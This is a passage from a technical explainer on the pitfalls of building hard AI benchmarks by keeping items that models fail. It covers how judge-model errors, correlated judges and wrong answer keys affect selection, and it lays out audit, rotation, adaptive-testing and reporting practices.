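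The method is strict about wrong answer keys but also rejects many valid problems. Of the problems that had passed the quality grading, GPT-5 failed 18% of the Easy ones and 24% of the Medium ones. In early tests, the researchers had found ambiguities or wrong solutions in fewer than 5% of the problems from the model that wrote these two sets. Unless those tests missed most of the errors, GPT-5 mostly failed valid problems, either because they were too hard for it or because it happened to miss them on its only attempt.

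The judge's ability therefore limits how hard the items can be. A problem that only a better model could solve is excluded, and any model that solves everything the judge solves will score 100%. Woodward and colleagues accept this limit because a problem too hard for GPT-5 is of little use for training the small models they study. They also warn that their pipeline may favour the model families that wrote and filtered the problems, and say they do not intend the datasets for benchmarking.

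The effect on a comparison between models can be large. Suppose two models each reliably solve 70 of 100 valid problems, 55 of them in common. If the first model is the verifying judge, only the 70 problems it solves remain. It scores 100% on them and the second model scores 79%, although the two are equally good.

The datasets' scores give mixed evidence that problems favour models from the same family as the model that wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 89.0% to 81.5% on the Easy problems, which a larger Gemini model wrote. But it scored 30.2% to Claude's 44.5% on the Hard problems, which also came from a Gemini model. Each set has only 80 test problems, so the gap on the Easy set could be due to chance.

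A judge that tests problems by solving them also can't catch problems that give away too much. Each problem came with a list of mathematical conventions, and in a few cases the list revealed part of the method. This made the problem easier for GPT-5 to solve and so more likely to pass the check. The researchers noticed this only after training a model. When they corrected the lists, performance on the test problems fell from about 60% to 54%.

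If a builder keeps only items that a filter model fails and a judge model solves, each item's difficulty has to lie between the abilities of the two models. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) selects training data this way. It first keeps 815,300 problems that the small model Qwen3-8B failed on all four attempts, then drops those that a stronger reasoning model could not solve, which leaves 459,600. The 44% dropped in the second step include both very hard problems and problems with wrong answer keys, and the procedure does not separate them.

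Such a set measures how much of the gap between the filter model and the judge a model has closed, which is useful if that gap is of interest. *ToolGate* (2026), for example, looks for questions that a strong model can answer with the simulation software FEniCSx but not without it. Two initial checks without the software left 256 questions. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then solved 121 of them without the software, leaving 135. With its reasoning switched off, it solved only 49, which would have left 207. Letting the model reason too little would therefore have overstated how many questions need the software.

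For a general benchmark, the gap is harder to interpret. A small DeepSeek model scored 0.3% on Woodward and colleagues' Hard problems, so nearly all of them are problems that GPT-5 solved and this model can't. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44.5%, which may mean that its ability lies between the two, or that it solves different problems from GPT-5, many of which filtering with GPT-5 removed.

### Selecting on a grading judge's verdict

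When a builder keeps an item because a grading judge marked a response as a failure, the judge's errors decide part of the selection. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly marks a good response as a failure with probability e, and a program tries n versions of an item until the judge reports a failure, the chance of at least one false report is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ,

assuming that the errors are independent. With a 10% error rate and five tries, 41% of items would end in a reported failure even if the model under test never failed. With a 1% error rate and 100 tries, 63% would.

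Safety tests often use a program to search for prompts that lead a model to give a harmful response, and count a success if the judge model flags any of the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how often the judge is right. The researchers collected responses from four open-weight models and had people rate 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5, with ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

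A judge model had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but human raters agreed on only 1,437 (22%). The other 78% of apparent successes were therefore false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but its counts are clear.

The researchers then tested four other judges, all specialised safety models released by 2024, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Three scored 51%, 54% and 59%, where guessing would score 50%. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful did not solve the problem.

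Every harmless response in the test had already misled one judge, and the test left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so these near-chance scores do not measure how well the judges would do on ordinary responses. The low accuracy still matters for safety tests, because they count exactly these flagged responses as successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tracks the responses as the search programs optimise their prompts over many steps. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat, the judges' scores did not rise consistently, and the judges' accuracy did not improve. The paper suggests the programs may be responding to noise in the judges. However, if a program had learned to exploit a judge, that judge's scores should have risen. People rated only flagged responses, so their ratings can't show whether the programs produced more of them as the search went on.

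The evidence that judge errors distort comparisons is stronger. The researchers corrected each method's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

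They also propose keeping only the 41 types of request on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Part of this gain is automatic, because they chose the types by the same accuracy they then report. The selection also fits the set to the judges by leaving out harms that the judges recognise poorly.

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) uses three judges instead of one. It starts with 45 prompts, 15 each for reasoning, following instructions and using tools. Each comes with a written description of correct behaviour. A program rewrites each prompt up to five times, stopping once the judges confirm that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, has failed. If the judges disagree, GPT-4o-mini decides.

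All 45 prompts ended in a confirmed failure. The judges disagreed on none of the reasoning prompts, 2 of the tool-use prompts and 5 of the 15 instruction prompts. One of these five asked for a summary in exactly three sentences and also a detailed explanation. Llama wrote several paragraphs, which two judges called a failure and one accepted. GPT-4o-mini sided with the majority. The description of correct behaviour put the three-sentence limit first, but a person could reasonably read the prompt either way. No human raters checked the descriptions.

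The instruction prompts also took more rewriting, with an average of 2.4 versions compared with 1.1 for the other two groups. Khandelwal treats the extra rewriting as a sign of difficulty, but it also gave the judges more chances to report a false failure on the prompts that were hardest for them to grade.

Two models both rewrote prompts and helped judge the responses, so the judging was not independent of the prompt writing. Llama 3.3 70B was the main writer of new versions of the prompts and one of the three judges. GPT-4o-mini took over the rewriting when the first version had not produced a failure, and it also settled split votes. A model that wrote a prompt to cause a particular failure may be biased toward finding that failure in the response.

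Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, according to the paper. Those figures seem to come from a pilot with 30 prompts, and the vote counts for all 45 prompts give 87% to 91%. In both cases, Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is slightly below zero. Khandelwal explains that nearly every verdict was "fail", so two judges who mostly voted "fail" regardless of the responses would also agree most of the time.

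The procedure makes the votes this one-sided because it stops only once it has confirmed a failure, and the agreement figures use the votes from that final attempt. The figures show how the judges vote on confirmed failures, but not whether the judges can tell a failure from a correct response.

### Benchmarks that test the judge

When the judge is the model under test, the selection can favour or penalise particular judges, depending on which model wrote the material.

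*JudgeBench* has a judge choose the better of two responses to a question, one correct and one incorrect. To make the pairs hard, it uses difficult questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. Both responses come from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in style.

The labels come from existing answer keys and program tests. Some correct responses had failed the automatic check because of their format, so the builders had GPT-4o-mini check the answers again and dropped the cases where the two checks disagreed. This left 350 pairs. A judge evaluates each pair in both orders and has to choose correctly overall. The paper compares scores with 50%, but a judge that guessed at random, independently each time, would choose correctly in both orders only 25% of the time.

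The builders expected the pairs to be unusually hard for GPT-4o because they consist of questions on which it is unreliable. They argue that this bias is "confined to the model used for response generation" and that the test is fair to all other models. To check, they built another 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Judge (2024 models) | GPT-4o's pairs, % | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs, % |
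|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Claude led by 8 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed by 9 on its own pairs. A 17-point change is unlikely to be due to chance, so writing the pairs does substantially lower a model's score on them. The builders also report that the gaps between other models were similar on both sets, which supports their claim for unrelated models. But a model from the generator's family is likely to share more of its mistakes, as in the earlier example with models A, B and C, and a comparison of models in general could hide this.

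JudgeBench also shows how closely judging depends on solving. It compared four models' scores as judges with their scores when answering the same questions directly. For three of the four, the two scores were within about 2 points of each other, but the overall scores hide differences between subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging maths answers than at solving the problems (75% compared with 59%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (60% compared with 74%). A judge that only reads an answer may therefore be limited by its solving ability, much like one that has to produce the answer itself.

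*RankJudge* gets its labels by inserting known flaws into conversations. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same source document and puts one flaw, such as a contradiction or an invented answer, into a single turn of one of them. It then checks that the flaw is in the intended turn and that there are no other flaws. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

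Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed verification. The builders dropped another 118 on which the 21 judges were all right or all wrong, because those pairs can't help rank the judges. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to rate the judges and the remaining 703 pairs on a common scale. In this model, a judge j with strength θ(j) is right about a pair q with difficulty θ(q) with probability θ(j)/(θ(j) + θ(q)).

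People then checked a random sample of 120 pairs and found 17 (14%) that had a wrong label or allowed more than one answer. These were concentrated among the hardest pairs. The builders removed the 17 and then the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, another 34.

This cut probably leaves many faulty pairs in the benchmark. If 14% of the 703 pairs were faulty, there were about 100. Even if the other 34 removed pairs were all faulty, removing them and the 17 would leave about 49 faulty pairs among the final 652, or 8%. The sample was small, so the true number could be from about 10 to 100. However, putting the hardest 5% back hardly changes the ranking of the judges, so a few dozen faulty pairs may not affect it much.

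The builders also trained a small model on the hardest fifth of the pairs, and it scored less than half as well as when they trained it on the easiest three fifths. They take this as further evidence that some of the hardest pairs are mislabeled. It is weaker evidence than the human check, because a small model may also learn less from correctly labeled hard examples.

In RankJudge, the model that writes the pairs has an advantage in judging them, the opposite of what happened in JudgeBench. GPT-5.5 ranked second on pairs it had written and seventh on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own pairs and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

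This may be because the two benchmarks create mistakes differently. JudgeBench uses errors that the generator made unintentionally, so the same model tends to miss them again as a judge. RankJudge tells the generator what flaw to write, such as an evasive answer. A judge that classifies answers the same way as the generator will recognise the flaw more easily, and the verification step keeps only pairs in which GPT-5.5 detected it. Knowing that a model wrote the items is therefore not enough to predict whether that model's score will be too high or too low.

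*A Coin Flip for Safety* builds a test for judges by the more familiar method of keeping the responses they get wrong. Its JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses for which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. To test whether responses selected this way are also hard for a judge not used in the selection, the researchers left out each judge in turn. One judge, for example, labeled 54% of all responses correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three had all got wrong.

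Some of these responses may have wrong human labels, and a judge that is right about those responses loses marks. When the researchers reviewed 90 labels from outside workers, they disagreed with 5%. If 5% of the labels in the balanced set of 2,746 responses are wrong, then by the limit π/f from the previous section, up to 14% of the 971 could be mislabeled.

### An audit of the labels in judge benchmarks

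Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks. Four of these test judges and reward models, which are models trained to score responses. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items and used a statistical model from educational testing. It gives a model of ability θ this probability of agreeing with an item's label:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

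Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The value c is the probability of agreement for very weak models, and d is the probability for very strong ones.

Stronger models agree with the label more often than weaker models do if a hard item is labelled correctly, but less often if the item is mislabelled. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits better.

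Land and Bikel flagged 874 items. Of the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels, not counting items where the best answer was a matter of opinion. An item in one of the benchmarks is about business etiquette in Japan. The response labelled as better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the other gives ordinary advice about titles and punctuality. Land and Bikel blame the wrong label on an earlier judge model's preference for long answers, and later judges are scored against that label.

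| Benchmark and part | How the builders got the labels | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Existing exam answers, checked by a program and a model | 14% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two judge models had to agree | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program checked each constraint | 21% |
| RM-Bench, chat (easy) | A model added errors to a good response | 15% |
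| RM-Bench, chat (hard) | The same, with a short good response and a detailed flawed one | 32% |

The two RM-Bench rows show how making a test harder can damage its labels. The easy and hard versions use the same kind of planted error, but in the hard version the "good" response is so brief that a careful reader may prefer the detailed one despite its error. Many strong models preferred the detailed response, and the flagged share doubled.

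A judge can also score higher by agreeing with wrong labels. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the judge benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included the items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data to find out.

The audit relies on models to check labels that other models often helped produce. GPT-5.4 judged which flagged labels were wrong after reading several strong models' assessments, so the 95% mostly measures agreement with those models. If strong models make the same mistake, a correct label looks wrong. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review. Deleting them all automatically would fit the benchmark to the strong models' shared assessments.

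### Whether a panel of judges helps

Builders often use several judges in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same items. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Even a very large panel can't exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judge models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the majority of 100 human annotators 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

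The panel also scored about the same as its best judge on one dataset (72.0% compared with 71.8%) and trailed the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

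Stronger judges' errors can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench 2. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models did not help much, because across the study's six frontier judges, errors were about as correlated between companies as among Google's own models.

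Wrong labels may account for part of this correlation. Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of the items in RewardBench 2, and when three judges all reject a wrong label, they appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation, but they tested ten weaker judges that were wrong more than a third of the time. The same number of bad labels could affect the correlation much more for judges that are wrong 8% of the time. On a second dataset, with safety preferences, the correlation was 0.60.

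To see how such a correlation affects a selected benchmark, suppose the builder in the first example requires three verifying judges, each as accurate as the original judge, to admit each item. The last row is calculated by assuming that an item's chance of admission follows a Beta distribution, with the same correlation for valid and invalid items.

| Verification | Valid items admitted | Invalid items admitted | Invalid share of survivors |
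|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 20% | 16% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 86% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 | 92% | 10% | 9% |

The panel nearly halves the share of surviving items that are invalid, which may justify using it. But a builder who assumed the judges' errors were independent would expect fewer than one invalid item per hundred survivors, when the actual number is nine.

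Adding more copies of one judge model improves accuracy very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one small Qwen judge to 48.2% with five. Mixing model families was not enough to make the judges' errors independent when they all used the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median score of three language models with the best single judge and never found the median clearly better.

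Combining strong and weak judges makes the errors more varied. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six frontier judges, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the weaker models also made more mistakes. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more than the 90.0% for the six frontier judges but less than the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok.

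Agreement among judges is least reliable on the items that selection tends to keep. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several types of request but mostly disagreed with the human raters. A builder who sends only split votes to human reviewers would miss those cases.

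## Checking a selected benchmark before relying on its scores

In an invented example, a team wants a hard chemistry test and has a language model write 4,000 short-answer questions from textbooks. A grading judge compares responses with the answer keys. The team sets aside 500 questions at random and runs three filter models, A, B and C, once on each of the other 3,500. All three fail the same 700, so the team could announce a 700-question test on which three leading models score zero. The table lists seven checks to make before announcing it, in the order the team should do them.

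| Check | What it detects | What it costs here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set aside a random sample before filtering | Accuracy and key errors without selection | About 100 hard questions that the sample contains | Everything about the survivors |
| 2. Run the filter models again | Failures by chance | 2,100 responses | Faults that recur on every attempt, such as wrong keys |
| 3. Test held-out models from other families | Difficulty particular to the filter models | 1,200 responses per model | Wrong keys and weaknesses that all models share |
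| 4. Rotate the filter models | The penalty for having been a filter | 280 more responses from a held-out model | Bias common to all the filters |
| 5. Have outside experts audit questions blind | Wrong keys and ambiguous questions | About 400 hours of expert time | Mistakes that the experts share with the writer |
| 6. Regrade a sample of responses | Errors by the grading judge | A few hours of expert time | Wrong keys, if the graders rely on them |
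| 7. Compare the skills required | Drift to a different skill | Labelling two samples | Changes within a skill |

### Checks that need only model runs

The 500 unselected questions are the team's only record of the pool before selection. Model A answers 60% of them correctly. A builder who has already filtered every question can run the same filter on a dataset with known label errors, as Guo recommends, though the resulting error rate applies to that dataset rather than to the builder's own questions.

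On fresh attempts at the 700 survivors, A scores 15%, B 14% and C 12%. The zeros came partly from chance, as the earlier formula for fresh attempts predicts. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Its filter ran each model once at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always repeats its answer. A rerun at that setting would mostly reproduce the same failures, so a builder should also rerun the models at their default settings.

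Model D comes from a company that supplied none of the filters. D and A both score 60% on the unselected sample, but D scores 25% on the survivors, 10 points more than A. The standard error of that gap is about 2 points. D therefore also loses points because the survivors are hard or faulty, but A loses more.

Burkert and colleagues tried to limit this bias by keeping the strongest models out of their filter. They used five cheaper or older models and accepted a sentence if at least two misjudged it. They then rescored all models on the sentences that qualified without counting a given family's errors. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model reached only 0.36. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, and Google's and OpenAI's moved by 0.02 or less. The xAI models that gained included Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, although the only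 Grok model in the filter was the older Grok 4.1 Fast. A newer model from the same family as a filter model is therefore a poor choice of held-out model.

Rotation gives the filter models a fairer score. In the chemistry project, B and C both failed 980 questions, and A had answered 280 of these (29%) correctly. A's original responses are valid here because they weren't used to choose the 980. D scores 31% on the same questions, so most of the 10-point gap came from A's role as a filter. The team can repeat this for B and C, but each rotation produces a different set of questions, so the team should compare each filter model with D on the same set and not rank A, B and C by their rotated scores.

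*ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, selected its questions using the same models it evaluated. It kept the 100 multiple-choice questions that those models missed most often. Keeping the hardest half of the pool did not guarantee that every question was hard, as the models averaged 94.1% on the easiest one kept.

### Checks that need people

For the audit, the team draws 200 survivors and 200 unselected questions at random and mixes them. Two outside chemists work on each question from their own sources, without seeing the key, the models' answers or which group the question came from. A third chemist settles disagreements. At half an hour per question, the two main reviewers need 400 hours in total.

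The chemists find wrong keys in 40 of the 200 survivors, or 20%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points, so roughly 100 to 180 of the 700 survivors have wrong keys. In the unselected sample, 10 of the 200 keys are wrong, or 5%, so selection has raised the share about fourfold.

The team can't use another benchmark's error rate, because rates vary too much. *MMGist* checked the 695 questions that all 12 of its models had failed and found faults in 27.8%. Of the ImageNet pictures that every classifier failed, more than twice that share had wrong labels.

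A judge model can't simply replace the chemists either. Two judge models in Guo's study found wrong labels in 4% of ImageNet-A, while a human volunteer found them in 10%. Human reviewers should also work without the answer key if possible. In M-GATE, linguists didn't know which models a sentence had fooled, but they saw the author's label and explanation. They rejected about 17% of the sentences, and might have disagreed with more if they hadn't seen the label and explanation.

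An audit should also focus on the questions that passed the earlier checks. Huang and colleagues used a program to remove 6,113 exam questions that depended on a missing picture, and they checked that it wasn't deleting sound questions. They had to read through all 148 subjects to find another 2,180 that the program had missed.

Deleting the 40 faulty questions leaves 660, of which about 100, or 15%, still have undetected wrong answer keys. The team can pay to check the other 500 or publish only the 160 that passed. Cutting the hardest questions without checking them, as *RankJudge* did with 5% of its questions, is cheaper but can also remove sound ones. If the team corrects a question's key instead of deleting the question, it should run the filter models on it again, since it may be easy.

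Next, the team regrades D's responses to the 200 audited survivors. A second judge model first marks where it disagrees with the original judge. People then read all 200 responses, because both judges can make the same mistake. The original judge had marked 50 responses as correct. The people accept 8 more, which used different units or notation, and reject 2 of the original 50, leaving 56 correct. All 56 are on the 160 questions with correct keys, so D scores 35% on those questions.

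Grading faults can be much larger than this. On one subject, Huang and colleagues scored the same model at 20.8% when a program searched its text for an answer letter, and at 93.9% when the model had to put the letter in a marked box. Another model copied the Chinese character in the prompt's example and answered with a traditional Chinese sequence instead of A to D. On one subject, 827 of its 828 unreadable responses were real answers. A builder who used such a model as a filter would keep hundreds of questions that the model had answered in the wrong format.

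A builder can test a verifying judge by planting known faults in items. Huang and colleagues gave ten candidate judges items with wrong keys, unsupported facts or malformed options, and every competent judge caught all of them. Planted faults are probably easier to spot than a generator's accidental ones, so a perfect result is a minimum requirement, not an estimate of the judge's accuracy. Their earlier panel had required three judges to agree, but two of them approved 99% and 92% of all items, so the decision depended mostly on the third, which approved 36%.

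For the last check, the chemists label each sound question by whether it mainly requires reasoning or recall of an obscure fact. Recall questions make up 38 of the 190 sound unselected questions (20%) but 64 of the 160 sound survivors (40%). The table shows how D scores on each kind after regrading.

| Sound questions | Reasoning | Recall | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected sample | 103 of 152 (68%) | 17 of 38 (45%) | 120 of 190 (63%) |
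| Survivors | 42 of 96 (44%) | 14 of 64 (22%) | 56 of 160 (35%) |

If the surviving questions had the original mix of 80% reasoning and 20% recall, D would score 39%. The change in mix therefore accounts for about 4 of the 28 points that D lost, and most of the drop comes from lower scores within each kind of question.

A filter can shift the mix much further. Huang and colleagues discarded an early version of their benchmark about Taiwan, which kept questions that a model could not answer without the source document and ended up with questions about registration fees and edition numbers. Labelling questions by skill also does not show how difficulty is spread within each skill. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proposes comparing that spread with the one the builder intended, because a benchmark with too many questions at one difficulty level favours models that are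 good at that level.

The team originally claimed that three leading models score 0% on 700 questions. It can now report that a model that wasn't used to select the questions scores 35% (±7 points) on 160 questions with verified answer keys, compared with 63% (±7) on verified questions from the unselected sample. This is good evidence that selection made the questions harder.

### Comparing models with people: AdvScore

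An audit shows whether experts agree with a key, but not whether people in general find the question easier than models do. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure of this called AdvScore. They first fit a simpler version of the curve from item response theory that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels:

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is now the ability of a person or a model, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The score of an item is then

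AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ)/(1 + δ).

- μ is the margin. It is the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the probability that skilled models do. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group.
- δ is the average deviation among the experts' probabilities of answering correctly. It is meant to lower the score of ambiguous items.
- κ rewards items that separate strong from weak test-takers. It is 1 − exp(−T), where T is the area under the curve a²P(1 − P) over all abilities. That area works out to a, so κ = 1 − exp(−a).

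If skilled people have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly and skilled models have a 50% chance, with δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.9, the score is 0.3 × 1.9/1.1, or 0.52. If the item's key is wrong, people who know the right answer are marked wrong along with the models, so the margin and the score are both close to zero. A filter based only on models' failures would keep the item.

The penalty for ambiguity is weaker than it looks because Sung and colleagues calculate δ from the fitted curve, not from the spread of the experts' actual answers. If ability makes no difference on a confusing item, a is near zero, the curve gives every expert about a 50% chance of answering correctly, and δ is near zero. The item still scores close to zero, but only because the curve gives people and models almost the same chance.

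Sung and colleagues used ten models released by 2024 to compare four sets of questions, including AdvQA, which they built themselves. For AdvQA, writers in a competition produced 399 trivia questions while watching how models responded. Eight teams of trivia experts answered the questions, and 182 remained after editing. The researchers also had answers from crowd workers. The other three sets were TrickMe, which has quiz questions written to fool models; FM2, which has claims to judge true or false; and Bamboogle, which has questions that require combining two facts.

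| Dataset | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Discrimination κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

FM2 and Bamboogle had had negative scores since 2022, meaning that models did better than people on them. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply as newer models entered the calculation. AdvQA's score fell least. AdvQA's lead may be partly due to who answered its questions, since a stronger group of people raises the human margin over models. Its human answers include those of the trivia teams, whereas Bamboogle's came only from crowd workers.

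AdvScore therefore suits questions that capable people can answer. On a graduate-level exam, most people fail too, so the margin is near zero or negative even if the question is sound and separates models well. Using only specialists would help with a single narrow subject, if enough of them took part to fit the curve. On an exam like Humanity's Last Exam, hardly anyone could answer questions across subjects, and each question has only a few possible respondents. Sung and colleagues list the need for expert answers as a limitation even for trivia.

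### Choosing items that separate models

A builder whose aim is to rank models doesn't need items that all of them fail. Item response theory measures how much an item reveals about a model's ability by its Fisher information:

I = a²P(1 − P).

For a given discrimination a, an item provides the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. With a = 2, the information is 1.0 at a 50% chance and 0.19 at 5%, so it takes about five items at 5% to provide as much information as one at 50%.

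Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to give each model its own test. They fitted a and b for every item in six established benchmarks from the results of 102 models. Their program estimates a new model's ability, gives it the item with the most information at that ability, updates the estimate from the response, and repeats this for a set number of items. Stronger models therefore receive harder items, and the program reports estimated ability instead of accuracy.

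They tested the method on versions of six models saved at different points in training. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability, and how much scores varied between successive versions of the same model. Lower values are better on both measures.

| | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Chosen items, estimated ability |
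|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the change in the ranks came from estimating ability, while choosing items mainly reduced the variation. Hofmann and colleagues also compared their adaptive test with MAGI, a harder version of MMLU made by selecting items. Although MAGI was harder, it predicted results elsewhere less well than the adaptive test did, with a rank distance of 14.5 compared with 8.3 when both used 1,848 items.

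The adaptive tests also contained far fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in sets of 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in randomly chosen sets. A model's ability has little effect on whether it is marked correct on a mislabelled question, so the question's discrimination (a) is low and the program rarely chooses it.

This protection weakens at the top of the difficulty scale. If none of the 102 models solved an item, the fitted curve can't show whether the item is very hard or has a wrong answer key, and all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A model better than the original 102 would quickly reach them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly with new models. They tested relatively small open models during training, so their results are weaker evidence about comparisons between today's leading models.

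Fitting the curves also takes many models. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), even hundreds of models give much less precise item values than the large groups of people used to calibrate human exams. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a new benchmark may have no calibrated items at all. The chemistry team has none, and has results from only four models. It could still keep questions that one or two of its three filters solved, as a crude way to favour items that separate models.

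*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that giving each model a different test also makes direct comparison and replication harder, and that the chosen items may no longer represent the whole benchmark. But this approach lets the tester stop early. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* stops once it can tell two models apart with a chosen level of confidence. It used 32% fewer items than adaptive tests of fixed length and cost 39% less.

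### Replacing items over time

Even a well-checked set of hard items gets easier as models improve. A builder who has recorded each item's difficulty, as Huang and colleagues did, can select a harder set from the same pool, but only until models can answer the whole pool.

Rolling replacement goes further by adding new items and retiring old ones on a schedule. Phan and colleagues plan to do this with HLE-Rolling, a version of Humanity's Last Exam that they will keep revising. They had already revised the exam once, in April 2025, when they removed errors that members of the public had correctly reported in a bounty programme. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search tools, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Models' scores stayed similar after these changes. The organisers moved the old results to a separate leaderboard, HLE-preview,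 to avoid confusion between the two versions.

Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can mislead. Suppose version 2 of a 500-question test replaces 100 questions. An old model scored 42% on version 1, and a new model scores 45% on version 2. On the 400 questions that both versions share, the old model scored 44% and the new one 43%. The apparent progress comes entirely from the 100 questions that differ between versions. A builder should keep a large set of questions the same across versions and report scores on it separately.

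If the builder retires questions that the latest models solve, each update is another round of selection on failure and needs the same checks as the first. Retiring questions because they are old or faulty avoids this selection.

### What to publish, and how to read a benchmark that leaves it out

A builder who has made these checks should publish:

- the name, version and settings of every filter model, the date of selection and the number of attempts;
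- the exact rule for keeping an item, and how many items remained after each step;
- scores on the unselected sample and on fresh attempts, with filter models marked as such;
- the audit's sample size, its definition of a fault and its result;
- the judge's prompt, how often it approved items or accepted responses, and how often people disagreed with it;
- the difficulty of each item, all corrections and withdrawals, and a version number.

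Some builders publish part of this. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) names its three filter models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and explains how it chose its hardest groups of tasks from a pool of 599. Huang and colleagues give the share of readable responses beside each score. They also disclose that their leaderboard had used a more lenient way of reading answers than the paper described. Correcting this changed 185 of 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than 10 points.

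If a builder reports only the size of the pool and the number of survivors, a reader can still guess the pool's error rate and calculate the limit π/f from the section on wrong answer keys. Without those two counts, the reader can't calculate even this rough limit, and a lead of a few points on the benchmark is not a reason to prefer one model.

If the builder names the filter models but reports no fresh attempts by them, the reader should ignore those models' scores and compare only models from other families. If the builder doesn't name them, any model with a low score might be a filter model.

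Readers with access to the questions can also run a small audit. If an expert checks 30 random items and finds no wrong answer keys, the true share of wrong keys is probably below about 10%. If 6 of the 30 are wrong, the true share could be from 8% to 39%. That range is too wide for correcting the scores, but it shows that the benchmark needs a proper audit before anyone uses it to choose between models.
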